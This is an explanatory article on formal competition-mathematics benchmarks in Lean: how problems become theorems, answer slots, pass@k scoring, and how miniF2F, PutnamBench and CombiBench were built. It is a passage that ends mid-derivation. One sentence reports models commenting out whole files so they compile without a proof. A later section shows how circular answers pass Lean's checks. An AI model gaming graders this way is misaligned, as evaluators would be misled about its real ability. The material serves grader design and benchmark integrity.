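# Formal benchmarks of competition mathematics for language models, and how answer formats shape what they measure

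## How a competition question becomes a theorem a computer can check

A formal benchmark of competition mathematics is a collection of contest problems rewritten as theorems in a language a computer can check. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how well language models write proofs. The model writes a proof for each theorem, a program accepts or rejects it, and the score is the share of theorems with an accepted proof. Well-known examples are miniF2F, which draws mostly on high-school contests, PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam Competition for North American undergraduates, and CombiBench, which holds 100 combinatorics problems.

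Turning a contest problem into a formal theorem is fairly direct when the problem asks for a proof. But many problems ask the contestant to find something: a number, all the functions with some property, or whether an object of a certain kind exists. Whoever formalizes such a problem has to decide whether to write the answer into the theorem. If they do, the model only has to prove the answer correct; otherwise it has to find the answer first. Published scores come from both kinds of statement, sometimes for the same contest problems.

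### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks whether a proof written in a formal language establishes its theorem. Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean 4 are proof assistants. The examples here use Lean 4, which is also a programming language. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) describes the usual routine, which is to import the necessary definitions and theorems from a library, write a statement and a proof, and let Lean check the proof. The library is normally Mathlib, a community project that in August 2026 held about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors. Without it, anyone stating a fact about real numbers would first have to define the real numbers.

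People usually write Lean proofs using tactics, small programs that construct pieces of a proof, for instance by doing routine algebra, rather than writing out every logical step. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks the finished proof against the rules of the logic, so an ordinary bug in a tactic does not make Lean accept a false theorem. When researchers say that a proof "compiles", they mean that Lean processed the file without errors and the kernel accepted the proof.

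The one large exception is the word `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof or definition. Lean will still process a file that contains it, with a warning. According to *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's official manual, `sorry` relies on a special axiom from which anything follows. A theorem that depends on this axiom is therefore unproved, and the command `#print axioms` shows the dependence even when the `sorry` is in an earlier lemma.

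Benchmark problems come as files with a `sorry` where the proof should go, and the model must replace it with a proof. A file can compile without containing one. *CombiBench* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes turned the whole file into comments, which compiles because Lean ignores comments. Its grader first removes comments, then checks that the code contains no `sorry`, defines no new axioms, compiles, and matches the original statement exactly outside the gaps. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* goes further and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones. For these it recommends a tool named comparator, which compares a submission with a trusted copy of the problem.

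Lean's check does not show that the formal theorem matches the contest problem. If a formalizer types ℕ (the natural numbers) where the problem had ℝ (the real numbers), Lean will correctly check a proof about natural numbers without detecting the error. A person, or some other check outside Lean, has to compare the formal statement with the original question.

### A complete example: Putnam 1988 B1

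Problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam asks contestants to show that every composite number $ab$, with $a$ and $b$ integers of at least 2, has the form $xy + xz + yz + 1$ for some positive integers $x$, $y$ and $z$. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PUTNAMBENCH*, state it in Lean. Slightly rearranged, and with a `sorry` in place of the proof, their theorem reads:

```lean
theorem putnam_1988_b1 :
    ∀ a b : ℤ, 2 ≤ a → 2 ≤ b →
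      ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
        a * b = x * y + y * z + z * x + 1 := by
  sorry
```

The name comes first and the claim follows the colon. The symbol ∀ means "for all", ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and", → means "implies", and ℤ is the set of integers. The words `:= by` announce that a proof made of tactics comes next. OpenAI's GPT-4o found one on the first of ten attempts. Lightly condensed and fitted to the statement above, it runs:

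```lean
  intro a b ha hb
  use a - 1, b - 1, 1
  exact ⟨by linarith, by linarith, by linarith, by ring⟩
```

The `intro` line fixes arbitrary integers $a$ and $b$ and gives the names `ha` and `hb` to the assumptions that they are at least 2. The `use` line supplies the witnesses, that is, the particular values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ that make the existence claim true: $a-1$, $b-1$ and $1$. What remains is a claim in four parts joined by "and", and the `exact` line proves the parts in order. The first three fall to `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities. The first `linarith` derives $a-1>0$ from $a \ge 2$, the second does the same for $b-1$, and the third proves $1>0$. Finally `ring` expands both sides of the last part and confirms that they agree:

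$$(a-1)(b-1) + (a-1) + (b-1) + 1 = ab.$$

Nearly all the mathematics is in the `use` line. UT Austin's project page, *PutnamBench*, describes the choice of values there as the crucial step, after which automated tactics complete the proof. COPRA, a search program that builds proofs step by step by querying a language model, first tried $1$, $1$ and $ab-1$ in its Rocq version of the problem. Those values make the right-hand side $2ab$, so the equation is false, and COPRA had to back up and choose again.

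B1 is a proof problem, meaning that the contest asks only for a proof of a stated claim. A solver still has to find the witnesses, but they belong to the proof, and the theorem's statement is complete without them. *Logic*, a chapter of the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, has a simpler example, in which the proof that some real number lies between 2 and 3 begins by naming $5/2$.

### Questions that are not yet theorems

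"Find all real $x$ with $x^2 = 4$" is an instruction. It is neither true nor false, so there is no proof of it for Lean to check. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the equation $x^2 - 1 = 0$ as a basic example of problem-solving, alongside yes-or-no questions and requests for a counterexample. These are all answer problems, in which the contestant must find an object or a truth value and prove it correct.

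The instruction becomes a theorem once somebody adds an answer. In the answer-given setting, the formalizer does so:

```lean
theorem square_four_given :
    {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = {2, -2} := by
  sorry
```

The left side is the set of all real numbers whose square is 4. To prove that the two sets are equal, the prover must show that 2 and −2 satisfy the equation and that no other real number does. The second claim follows from $x^2 - 4 = (x-2)(x+2)$. The theorem therefore matches the contest question, except that it states the answer.

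In the answer-withheld setting there are two gaps:

```lean
abbrev square_four_answer : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem square_four_withheld :
    {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = square_four_answer := by
  sorry
```

The first `sorry` is the answer slot. Its type, `Set ℝ`, tells the model that the answer should be a set of real numbers, but gives no hint of which ones. The model replaces the first `sorry` with `{2, -2}` and the second with a proof. (Lean would also accept the set `{x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4}` in the slot, a circular answer, and ruling that out takes a separate rule.)

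The slot can hold much more complicated objects. The task in Putnam 2008 B5 is to find all continuously differentiable functions $f$ from the reals to the reals such that, for every rational $q$, the value $f(q)$ is rational and has the same denominator as $q$. Here the slot holds a set of functions, and the correct set consists of $x+n$ and $-x+n$ for every integer $n$. The theorem below the slot is that a function has the property exactly when it belongs to the set.

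Sun, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean*, write the difference in general form. A proof problem has the shape

$$\forall X.\; P(X) \to Q(X),$$

where $X$ stands for the objects in the problem, $P$ for what the problem assumes about them and $Q$ for what the solver has to prove. An answer problem has the shape

$$\exists \Psi.\; \forall X.\; P(X) \to Q(X, \Psi(X)),$$

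where $\Psi$ is the missing answer. It is a function because the answer may depend on the objects: asked how many subsets a set of $n$ elements has, one should reply with the formula $2^n$, which works for every $n$. In the $x^2=4$ example there is nothing for the answer to depend on, and $\Psi$ is just a set. The same goes for their own example, a 2026 problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) that asks for the least possible length of a side of a certain triangle. The answer is 245, and once someone substitutes 245, what is left is an ordinary theorem to prove.

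That substitution is the only formal difference between the settings. A model that fills the slot with the right answer has to prove the same theorem as a model that was given the answer. If it fills in a wrong answer, the resulting statement is false and can't be proved.

Some problems have many acceptable answers. Liu and colleagues distinguish find-all problems, such as solving an equation, from find-one problems, such as producing a Fermat number (a number of the form $2^{2^n}+1$) that is not prime. For a find-one problem, the formalizer has to pick one of possibly many acceptable answers even to write the answer-given statement.

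The terminology is inconsistent across papers. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) took "Hard Mode" from usage in the Lean community and named its opposite "Easy Mode", but other groups had already chosen different terms.

| Where the names appear | Answer-given | Answer-withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, *PUTNAMBENCH* | Task 2 | Task 1 |
| PutnamBench's public leaderboard | with-answer | no-answer |
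| Liu and colleagues, *CombiBench* | with solution | without solution |
| Liu and colleagues, *Discover and Prove* | Easy Mode | Hard Mode |
| Sun and colleagues | reduced, or theorem-proving | original, or answer-construction |

"Solution" is the term most likely to mislead, because papers use it differently. In CombiBench it means the final answer, so a model working "with solution" has been given the answer but not a proof. PutnamBench uses the word in the same sense in "factored solution", its term for an answer kept outside the theorem. *Beyond Theorem Proving* uses "solution" for the reasoning and "answer" for the result. "Easy Mode" can also mislead, since it is easy only compared with having to find the answer as well. A Putnam problem can still be very hard to prove when the answer is given.

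### What a score counts

Most mathematics benchmarks for language models don't use a proof assistant. MATH, a collection of 12,500 high-school contest problems, and GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school problems, state their questions in ordinary English, and graders usually compare the model's final answer with a key. This is easy to do, but it doesn't test the model's reasoning. Someone who thinks that $x^2$ means $2x$ will still find the correct positive solution of $x^2 = 4$ and be marked right. A formal benchmark would catch the mistake, because Lean checks every step. In the answer-given setting, though, the model no longer has to find the answer, which is what MATH and GSM8K test. In the answer-withheld setting, it has to find the answer and prove it correct.

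Formal grading is also all-or-nothing. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) point out in *FormalRewardBench* that a proof attempt failing at the final step receives the same zero as one hopeless from the start. Human contest graders can give partial credit, so a percentage on a formal benchmark does not translate into contest points.

Because one failed attempt means little, researchers usually let a model try several times. They report pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. Suppose a prover makes four attempts at each of ten problems. Its first attempts succeed on two problems, and its later attempts add three more. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@4 is 50%, and the prover is the same throughout. The effect can be much larger. If each attempt at some problem has an independent 5% chance of success, then 32 attempts have a chance of

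$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$$

of including a success. A score without its $k$ is close to uninterpretable.

Even $k$ is a poor measure of effort, because attempts vary in size. In the first PutnamBench experiments, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran GPT-4o at pass@10, so it wrote ten independent proofs for each problem. They ran COPRA at pass@1, but its single attempt could query the language model up to 60 times. Each solved one of the 640 Lean problems, 1988 B1 in both cases. COPRA made a tenth as many attempts as GPT-4o but could make up to six times as many model calls. A useful report therefore gives both the number of attempts and the compute used for each, whether in model calls, tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) or processor time.

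When the model has to supply the answer, more compute also gives it more guesses. On a yes-or-no question, it can try both answers in two attempts, and Lean will reject any purported proof of the wrong one. With a larger budget, the same approach works on harder questions. Sun and colleagues describe how AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, sampled hundreds of candidate answers to a problem and tried to prove the resulting statements. This is a legitimate way to solve a problem, but it differs from finding the answer on the first try, and a reader can't tell from pass@k alone which of the two happened.

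Suppose a prover scores 30% on a set of problems that ask for an answer. If the formal statements included the answers, the prover verified 30% of them, but the score doesn't measure how many it could have found itself. If the statements left the answers out, the prover found and proved 30%, provided that it filled the slots with real answers. The other 70% then includes both wrong answers and right answers that it could not prove.

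## How miniF2F, PutnamBench and CombiBench were built

Small teams wrote these benchmarks, mostly by hand, and each team had to decide how to handle problems that ask for an answer. In miniF2F and FIMO, the two oldest, the answer is part of the theorem. In 2024, PutnamBench moved the answer to a separate slot, which an evaluator can fill in or leave to the model. CombiBench did the same a year later.

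### miniF2F and FIMO

Before miniF2F, research groups mostly tested their provers on theorems from the library of whichever proof assistant they used, so their results were hard to compare. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) offered a common set of 488 problems. The first version covered Metamath and Lean, and parts of it also existed in Isabelle and HOL Light. Half of the problems form a test set, and the rest form a validation set that developers can use while still adjusting a prover.

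Only 40 of miniF2F's problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Another 120 come from two American contests for high-school students, the AMC and the AIME, and 68 are exercises in algebra, number theory and induction. The largest share, 260 problems, comes from MATH, whose questions all have a final answer, so more than half of miniF2F began as questions that asked for an answer. The benchmark has almost no geometry or combinatorics because in 2021 most proof assistants had little library support for either.

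Writing a statement took about 15 minutes on average, and reviewing one took about half that. The writers needed some training but didn't have to be experts.

The team dropped word problems whose difficulty lay mostly in turning the story into equations, because a formal statement already gives the prover those equations. For multiple-choice questions, they wrote the correct option into the theorem. They noted that a fairer competition would turn every option into a theorem and give credit only for proving the correct one, which amounts to withholding the answer but providing a short list of possibilities.

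Then there were questions that ask for a set or an example. Zheng and colleagues point to Problem 5 of the 1997 IMO, which asks for all pairs of positive integers with $a^{b^2} = b^a$. The solutions are $(1,1)$, $(16,2)$ and $(27,3)$. For questions like this they put the answer in the statement and asked for a proof that it is correct. They described this as the best approximation available and admitted that proving a supplied answer is "at times, a much easier exercise". They also expected trouble later, since a fair number of IMO problems are of this kind and a prover that starts with the answer isn't sitting the same exam as a human contestant. (The statements had other problems too: Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found mismatches between the English and formal versions of more than half of them and released a corrected set.)

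Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) intended *FIMO* to be a harder benchmark. They collected 245 algebra and number theory problems, counting sub-questions separately, from the IMO shortlists of 2006 to 2021. Each shortlist is the pool of candidates from which that year's exam is chosen. They had GPT-4 translate the problems into Lean 3 and checked the results by hand.

Their treatment of answers was very direct. Before translation, they appended the answer to the English question. One shortlist problem asks which positive integers $k$ and $n$ make $k^4 + n^2$ a multiple of $7^k - 3^n$, and GPT-4 received it with the extra sentence "The final answer is $(2,4)$." The prompt included worked examples of what to do next. One of them asks for $abc$, given three equations in $a$, $b$ and $c$, and comes with the answer −56. In Lean 4 syntax, its translation looks like this:

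```lean
theorem find_abc (a b c : ℝ)
    (h₀ : 3 * a + b + c = -3)
    (h₁ : a + 3 * b + c = 9)
    (h₂ : a + b + 3 * c = 19) :
    a * b * c = -56 := by
  sorry
```

The formal statement takes the equations as assumptions and claims that the product of the three numbers is −56. Supplying the answer hardly helps here, because the natural proof is to solve the equations, which gives $a=-4$, $b=2$ and $c=7$, and the product is then easy to compute.

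After each attempt, GPT-4 received Lean's error messages or a person's comments, for up to five rounds. Lean can only detect malformed statements, so the human comments dealt with meaning. For example, one problem is to prove that every set $X$ of 10,000 integers, none divisible by 47, has a 2,007-element subset with a certain property. In its first version, GPT-4 stated only that some such $X$ has such a subset. This is valid Lean, but it is easier to prove because the prover can choose $X$. A reviewer pointed out that $X$ was a premise, and GPT-4 corrected the statement in the next version.

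FIMO contains 149 of the 245 problems, 89 in algebra and 60 in number theory. These are the shortlist problems that GPT-4 could formalize with help in 2023, so the benchmark probably leans towards problems with simple statements.

### PutnamBench

The Putnam is an undergraduate contest, so it covers subjects that school olympiads leave out, such as analysis and abstract algebra. Tsoukalas and colleagues at UT Austin built PutnamBench from exams going back to 1962. Two doctoral students and five undergraduates formalized the problems over several months. The team published 640 problems in July 2024, all in both Lean 4 and Isabelle and 412 also in Rocq, for a total of 1,692 formalizations.

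Each formalization took roughly 25 minutes to write, longer than in miniF2F, mostly because the writer had to find the right undergraduate-level definitions in each library. A second person then spent about ten minutes checking it. At that rate, the writing alone would have taken about 700 hours.

The team wrote the Lean versions first, then the Isabelle and Rocq versions, keeping the same structure where they could. This was not always possible, because many of the Lean statements use subtypes, which let the formalizer treat a set such as the positive reals as a separate type, and Isabelle has no such mechanism.

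Algebra, with 253 problems, and analysis, with 226, are the largest subjects in the collection. Number theory has 107 and geometry 68, while linear algebra has 51 and abstract algebra 28. There are only 26 problems in combinatorics, nine in probability and eight in set theory. These counts add up to 776, so some problems evidently fall under more than one subject.

PutnamBench has few geometry and probability problems because of the libraries it relies on. Mathlib did not have enough Euclidean geometry for the team to state most geometry problems, though Rocq users have a large geometry library, GeoCoq. Probability problems could be stated, but often only with heavy theory. When Tsoukalas and colleagues announced the benchmark on the Lean community's forum, Eric Wieser remarked that Mathlib still lacked the area of a triangle. George Tsoukalas explained that they defined it as the volume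 of the convex hull of three points. He conceded that such a formalization can make a problem hard to prove even if the mathematics is easy. A low score on PutnamBench can thus partly reflect gaps in Mathlib.

The PutnamBench team released no formal proofs, not even the few from their own experiments, so that models could not learn them in training. They had searched the public repositories for each language and found no formal proofs of Putnam problems. They acknowledge that withholding proofs gives only partial protection, because models may have read the informal solutions. This matters a great deal when the answer is withheld, because published solutions contain the answers, and a model that remembers an answer can supply it without working it out.

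Releasing no proofs also had a drawback, because writing a proof is the best way to discover that a statement is wrong. Tsoukalas said on the forum that without proofs, the team could not be sure they had stated every problem in the most natural way.

The Lean part of PutnamBench has kept growing. It had 657 problems in March 2025, after volunteers helped add the 2024 contest, and the version used in *Ax-Prover* (2025), a paper on a proving system, had 660. The project page by Tsoukalas and colleagues now lists 672 problems in Lean, 640 in Isabelle and 412 in Rocq, for a total of 1,724 formalizations. Results from different months therefore have different denominators. The stated denominator can also be misleading. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported results out of 658 problems in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* but ran their model on 649, because the other nine did not work with their version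 of Lean.

### Putnam 2008 B5 and its answer slot

Each Putnam exam has two sessions, A and B, with six problems in each, arranged roughly from easiest to hardest. B5 is therefore the second-to-last problem of the second session. In 2008 it was the problem, mentioned earlier, about functions that preserve the denominator of every rational number. Tsoukalas and colleagues use it to show how an answer slot works. With the correct answer filled in, and slightly tidied, their version reads:

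```lean
abbrev solution : Set (ℝ → ℝ) :=
  {fun (x : ℝ) => x + n | n : ℤ} ∪ {fun (x : ℝ) => -x + n | n : ℤ}

theorem putnam_2008_b5
    (fqsat : (ℝ → ℝ) → ℚ → Prop)
    (hfqsat : ∀ f q, fqsat f q ↔
      ContDiff ℝ 1 f ∧ (∃ p : ℚ, p = f q ∧ p.den = q.den)) :
    ∀ f : (ℝ → ℝ), (∀ q : ℚ, fqsat f q) ↔ f ∈ solution := by
  sorry
```

The first two lines are the slot, which holds the functions $x+n$ and $-x+n$. In the theorem, `fqsat` names the condition at a single rational $q$. By `hfqsat`, the condition holds when $f$ is continuously differentiable (`ContDiff ℝ 1 f`) and $f(q)$ equals a rational $p$ with the same denominator as $q$. The last line claims that a function meets the condition at every rational exactly when it belongs to `solution`.

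Because of the symbol ↔, the prover has to argue in both directions. One direction is easy, since adding an integer to a fraction or changing its sign leaves the denominator alone. For the other, take a rational $a/b$ and a positive integer $m$. The values of $f$ at $a/b$ and at $a/b + 1/(bm)$ both have denominators that divide $bm$, so

$$\frac{f\!\left(\frac{a}{b}+\frac{1}{bm}\right)-f\!\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)}{1/(bm)}$$

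is an integer. As $m$ grows, this quotient approaches $f'(a/b)$, which must then be an integer too. A continuous derivative that takes integer values at all rationals is constant, so $f(x) = kx + n$ for some integer $k$, and $n = f(0)$ is an integer because 0 has denominator 1. Finally, $k$ must be 1 or −1. If $k=0$, then $f(1/2)$ is an integer, and if $|k| > 1$, then $f(1/|k|)$ is an integer, and in both cases the denominator is wrong.

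A contestant might guess $x+n$ and $-x+n$ after a few minutes of trying examples, but would still need the argument about derivatives. Giving the answer to this problem therefore leaves most of the work to be done.

Tsoukalas and colleagues define two tasks that use the same file. Task 1 leaves the answer slot empty, while Task 2 fills it in, as miniF2F does. All their experiments used Task 2. Tsoukalas explained on the forum that they didn't know of any system that tried both to find the answer and to prove it, and that their baselines could prove very little even with the answers filled in. Sun and colleagues note that most later work on PutnamBench has also used the versions with the answers filled in.

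The type of the answer slot depends on the question. For Putnam 2017 B2, the slot holds the number 16. For Putnam 2012 A3, which asks for a function in closed form, it holds $\sqrt{1-x^2}$. For a yes-or-no question, it holds a truth value. Putnam 2020 A3, for example, defines a sequence by $a_0 = \pi/2$ and $a_n = \sin(a_{n-1})$, and asks whether $\sum a_n^2$ converges. The series diverges, so the slot holds `False`. When the benchmark launched, readers immediately asked what would stop a model from filling a true-or-false slot with the question itself, and the benchmark had no rule against this.

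### How many problems need an answer

Tsoukalas and colleagues say that roughly 60% of Putnam problems require an answer along with a proof. Later counts found a lower share among PutnamBench's own problems. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu and colleagues count 340 of 660, and Sun and colleagues count 346 of 672, both 51.5%.

These figures need not conflict, because the first describes Putnam problems in general and the others describe only those in PutnamBench. Part of the gap may come from the missing probability problems, which usually ask for a value, and part may come from how problems are classified. *Conjecturing* (2025), a paper on how models come up with answers before formalizing them, uses 355 items from PutnamBench and 102 from CombiBench, after splitting questions that have several parts. It identifies 55 questions whose English text already gave the answer away, and rewords such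 questions. For example, "Prove that $B$ is a difference set" became "Prove or disprove that $B$ is a difference set". The two wordings can share the same formal claim, but the first is a proof problem and the second is an answer problem.

If 346 of the Lean problems in PutnamBench ask for an answer, the other 326 are proof problems, whose statements are the same whether or not the answers are withheld. A total score with answers withheld therefore mixes two kinds of task, and measuring the effect of withholding them requires a separate score for the answer problems.

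### CombiBench

None of these collections contained much combinatorics. *CombiBench*, by Liu and colleagues (a different Liu from the first author of FIMO and *Discover and Prove*), has 100 combinatorics problems in Lean 4. Ten are easy exercises from a school mathematics website. Another 42 come from a standard textbook by Richard Brualdi, with three chosen at random from each of its fourteen chapters. The benchmark also includes every IMO combinatorics problem since 2000 except one that depends on a picture, 36 in total. The remaining 12 come from other competitions.

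Five doctoral students and one master's student wrote the statements. All had at least a year's experience with Lean, and the group included a major contributor to Mathlib and a Mathlib reviewer. Apart from the simple problems, most still took them more than half an hour. Almost every IMO-level problem took over three hours, and a few took more than eight.

The main reason is that combinatorics problems tend to come with their own games, boards and rules. Mathlib has no ready definitions for these, so the formalizer has to write them. More than a quarter of the CombiBench files have over 20 lines of code, and the longest has 67. No statement in miniF2F or FIMO is longer than 15 lines.

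In CombiBench, 45 of the 100 problems ask for an answer, and these have slots in the style of PutnamBench. One textbook exercise asks how many permutations of $\{1,\dots,8\}$ leave no even number in its natural place. With shorter names, the formal version is:

```lean
abbrev num_perms : ℕ := sorry

theorem evens_all_move
    (S : Finset (Equiv.Perm (Finset.Icc 1 8)))
    (hS : ∀ p, p ∈ S ↔ (∀ k, Even k.1 → p k ≠ k)) :
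    S.card = num_perms := by
  sorry
```

Here `S` is a finite set of permutations, and `hS` is the assumption that a permutation `p` belongs to it exactly when `p` moves every even number. The claim is that the size of the set, `S.card`, equals the number in the slot. A student would use inclusion–exclusion on the four even numbers:

$$8! - 4\cdot 7! + 6\cdot 6! - 4\cdot 5! + 4! = 24{,}024.$$

A short program could also find the answer by checking all 40,320 permutations, so a system that can run code may not need the insight that the exercise is meant to teach. It would still have to prove the answer in Lean.

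CombiBench also came with a grading procedure for answers, which PutnamBench had lacked.

### Rewriting the older benchmarks

Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected problems for the 2024 IMO, wanted a common standard for stating such problems in Lean. In *Suggested formalization conventions*, Myers (2025) argued that if anyone used a future IMO as a challenge for formal provers, all entrants in a given year should work from a single Lean version. His rules in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, part of the IMOLean repository, are personal suggestions. He asks for problems in "standard mode", where the formal statement requires the solver to determine and prove everything a human contestant must.

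In practice each file has one theorem, called `result`. If the problem asks for an answer, the file also has an answer slot, called `answer`. If the answer depends on data in the problem, those data become inputs of `answer`. Comments explaining the formalization come out before a model sees the file, because human contestants don't get such explanations either. A person then judges whether the answer is a real one. Myers illustrates the layout with a joke, Problem 6 of the IMO of 1637, shown here with different letters:

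```lean
def answer : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem result :
    {k : ℕ | ∃ x y z : ℕ, x > 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ z > 0 ∧
      x ^ k + y ^ k = z ^ k} = answer := by
  sorry
```

The problem is to find the exponents $k$ for which $x^k + y^k = z^k$ has a solution in positive integers. The answer is $\{1, 2\}$, and proving it requires Fermat's Last Theorem.

Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, posted Lean versions of the problems and observed that all five outside geometry require the contestant to determine something. An answer-given version of that exam would have revealed the answers to five of the six problems.

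*Discover and Prove* applied the same approach to the two oldest benchmarks. Liu and colleagues had Lean experts rewrite the miniF2F test set and all of FIMO with answer slots, producing MiniF2F-Hard and FIMO-Hard. Two experts worked independently on each problem. No public Lean 4 version of FIMO existed, so the team also had to port every statement from Lean 3.

The team followed three principles. For "semantic accuracy", people compared each formal statement with the original problem, because the team did not trust automatic checks to catch changes of meaning. "Interpretability", which is close to Myers's standard mode, meant that the formal statement should ask for exactly what the contestant has to do. "Consistency" meant using a single house style, because a theorem's phrasing can affect whether a prover succeeds.

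One of their examples shows why this takes more than deleting the answer. In a miniF2F problem, the positive solution of $2x^2 = 4x + 9$ has the simplified form $\frac{a+\sqrt{b}}{c}$, and the task is to find $a+b+c$. The solution is $\frac{2+\sqrt{22}}{2}$, so the answer is 26. The original Lean statement had 26 as its conclusion but also assumed $c = 2$, which contestants are not given. Removing that assumption would make the theorem false, because $\frac{4+\sqrt{88}}{4}$ is the same number and gives 96. The annotators therefore had to define "simplified form" in Lean.

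Liu and colleagues count 70 answer problems among the 149 in FIMO-Hard. For the 244 problems in MiniF2F-Hard, they give a count of 194 when they describe the dataset and 197 when they report their main results. Both counts are about four in five, a much larger share than in PutnamBench or CombiBench, as expected given how heavily the benchmark draws on MATH.

| Benchmark | Problems | Languages at release | Who wrote the statements | Time to write one | Answer problems | Where the answer is |
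|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (2021) | 488 | Metamath, Lean; partly Isabelle and HOL Light | Trained practitioners | About 15 minutes | About 80% of the test set | In the theorem |
| FIMO (2023) | 149 | Lean 3 | GPT-4, with human checks | Not reported | 70 | In the theorem |
| PutnamBench (2024) | 640, later 672 in Lean | Lean 4, Isabelle, Rocq | Two doctoral students and five undergraduates | About 25 minutes | 346 of 672 | In a slot |
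| CombiBench (2025) | 100 | Lean 4 | Five doctoral students and one master's student | Over 3 hours for almost all IMO-level problems | 45 | In a slot |
| MiniF2F-Hard (2026) | 244 | Lean 4 | Lean experts, two per problem | Not reported | 194 or 197 | In a slot |
| FIMO-Hard (2026) | 149 | Lean 4 | Lean experts, two per problem | Not reported | 70 | In a slot |

### Reasons for giving or withholding the answer

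miniF2F included answers so that its problems could be stated as theorems. Ren and colleagues had a different reason for choosing the answer-given setting when they tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, on CombiBench. They wanted the evaluation to "focus solely on proof generation". This suits a specialised prover, whose developers mainly want to know how well it writes proofs.

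The arguments for withholding the answer concern difficulty and fairness to human contestants. Tsoukalas and colleagues hold that finding the answer can be most of the work of solving a problem, and the CombiBench team repeats the point. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu and colleagues call a supplied answer a substantial hint and worry that scores obtained with one overstate what models can do. Myers cares more about the comparison with people, arguing that a prover given the answer has not done what an IMO contestant does, however hard the proof was.

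These arguments are about what can happen, and the size of the effect varies from problem to problem. If a problem asks for a Fermat number that is not prime, all the difficulty is in finding $2^{32}+1$, because the proof is then a single division by 641. In Myers's joke, the answer $\{1,2\}$ is easy to guess, but the proof took mathematicians more than three centuries. Tsoukalas and colleagues add that the search for an answer often produces much of the proof. When it does, a solver who finds the answer unaided has already done part of what the answer-given version asks for, so the two versions differ less in difficulty than they would if finding the answer and proving it were separate tasks.

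## Why a proof that compiles may contain no real answer

When a benchmark withholds the answer, Lean checks that whatever the model puts in the answer slot has the right type and that the proof establishes the resulting theorem. A model can pass both checks by copying the question into the slot instead of solving it. Lean is working as designed here, and its users had been discussing the problem for years before PutnamBench appeared.

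### Find-one and find-all problems

In a find-one problem, any single correct answer will do. Sun and colleagues write such problems in the form already given for answer problems in general:

$$\exists \Psi.\; \forall X.\; P(X) \to Q(X, \Psi(X)).$$

Suppose the problem is to find a number strictly between two real numbers $a$ and $b$, where $a < b$. Here $X$ is the pair $(a,b)$, the assumption $P(X)$ is $a<b$, and $Q(X,Y)$ is the condition $a<Y<b$ that an answer $Y$ must meet. One answer is the rule $\Psi(a,b) = (a+b)/2$, and another is $(2a+b)/3$.

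A find-all problem asks for every correct answer:

$$\exists \Psi.\; \forall X.\; P(X) \to \forall Y\,\bigl(Y \in \Psi(X) \leftrightarrow Q(X,Y)\bigr).$$

Now $\Psi(X)$ is a set that must contain exactly the correct answers, and $Y$ stands for any candidate. If the problem is to find all real numbers whose square is a given $c \ge 0$, then $\Psi(c) = \{\sqrt c, -\sqrt c\}$. Setting $c=4$ gives the earlier example $x^2=4$, which the Lean version states as an equality of two sets.

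The wording of a problem doesn't always make clear whether one solution is enough or all are required. In *Beyond Theorem Proving*, Liu and colleagues formalize "solve $x^2-1=0$" both ways. The number 1 is a full answer to the find-one version, but the find-all version requires $\{-1,1\}$.

The order of the symbols also matters. $\Psi$ comes before $Y$, so one set has to work for every candidate. One of the find-all versions in *Beyond Theorem Proving* introduces $x$ before the answer, so the answer can depend on $x$. The set $\{y \mid x^2-1=0\}$ then meets the condition for each $x$, because it contains every real number if $x$ is a solution and is empty otherwise.

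Even with the right order, the find-all formula is true for every problem. If $\Psi(X)$ is $\{Y \mid Q(X,Y)\}$, the set of all correct answers, the part in brackets becomes $Q(X,Y) \leftrightarrow Q(X,Y)$. A proof that some $\Psi$ exists therefore doesn't show that the solver has solved the problem, which depends on the expression the solver writes for $\Psi$.

### How a circular answer gets through

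In Lean, this trick takes one line of proof:

```lean
abbrev square_four_answer : Set ℝ := {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4}

theorem square_four_withheld :
    {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = square_four_answer := by
  rfl
```

The first declaration passes because `{x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4}` is a set of real numbers, as the slot requires. In the theorem, Lean replaces `square_four_answer` with its definition. This makes both sides the same expression, so `rfl`, the reflexivity tactic, proves them equal. The file contains no `sorry`, but it also doesn't list the solutions, 2 and −2.

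Yes-or-no questions work the same way. Is $2^{32}+1$ prime? It isn't, so the slot should hold `False`. A solver who doesn't know this can write:

```lean
abbrev fermat_answer : Prop := Nat.Prime (2 ^ 32 + 1)

theorem fermat_question :
    Nat.Prime (2 ^ 32 + 1) ↔ fermat_answer :=
  Iff.rfl
```

The theorem now claims that $2^{32}+1$ is prime if and only if it is prime.

Problem 8 of the 2026 AIME II, the triangle problem with the answer 245, takes slightly more work to evade. In a triangle $ABC$ with $AB=BC$, let $I$ be the center of the inscribed circle. Triangles $ABC$ and $AIC$ have integer sides, and their perimeters are in the ratio $125:6$. The task is to find the smallest possible $AB$.

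Write $x$ for $AB$, $y$ for $AC$ and $z$ for $AI$, which equals $IC$ by symmetry. The ratio of the perimeters and the standard formula for the distance from a corner to $I$ give

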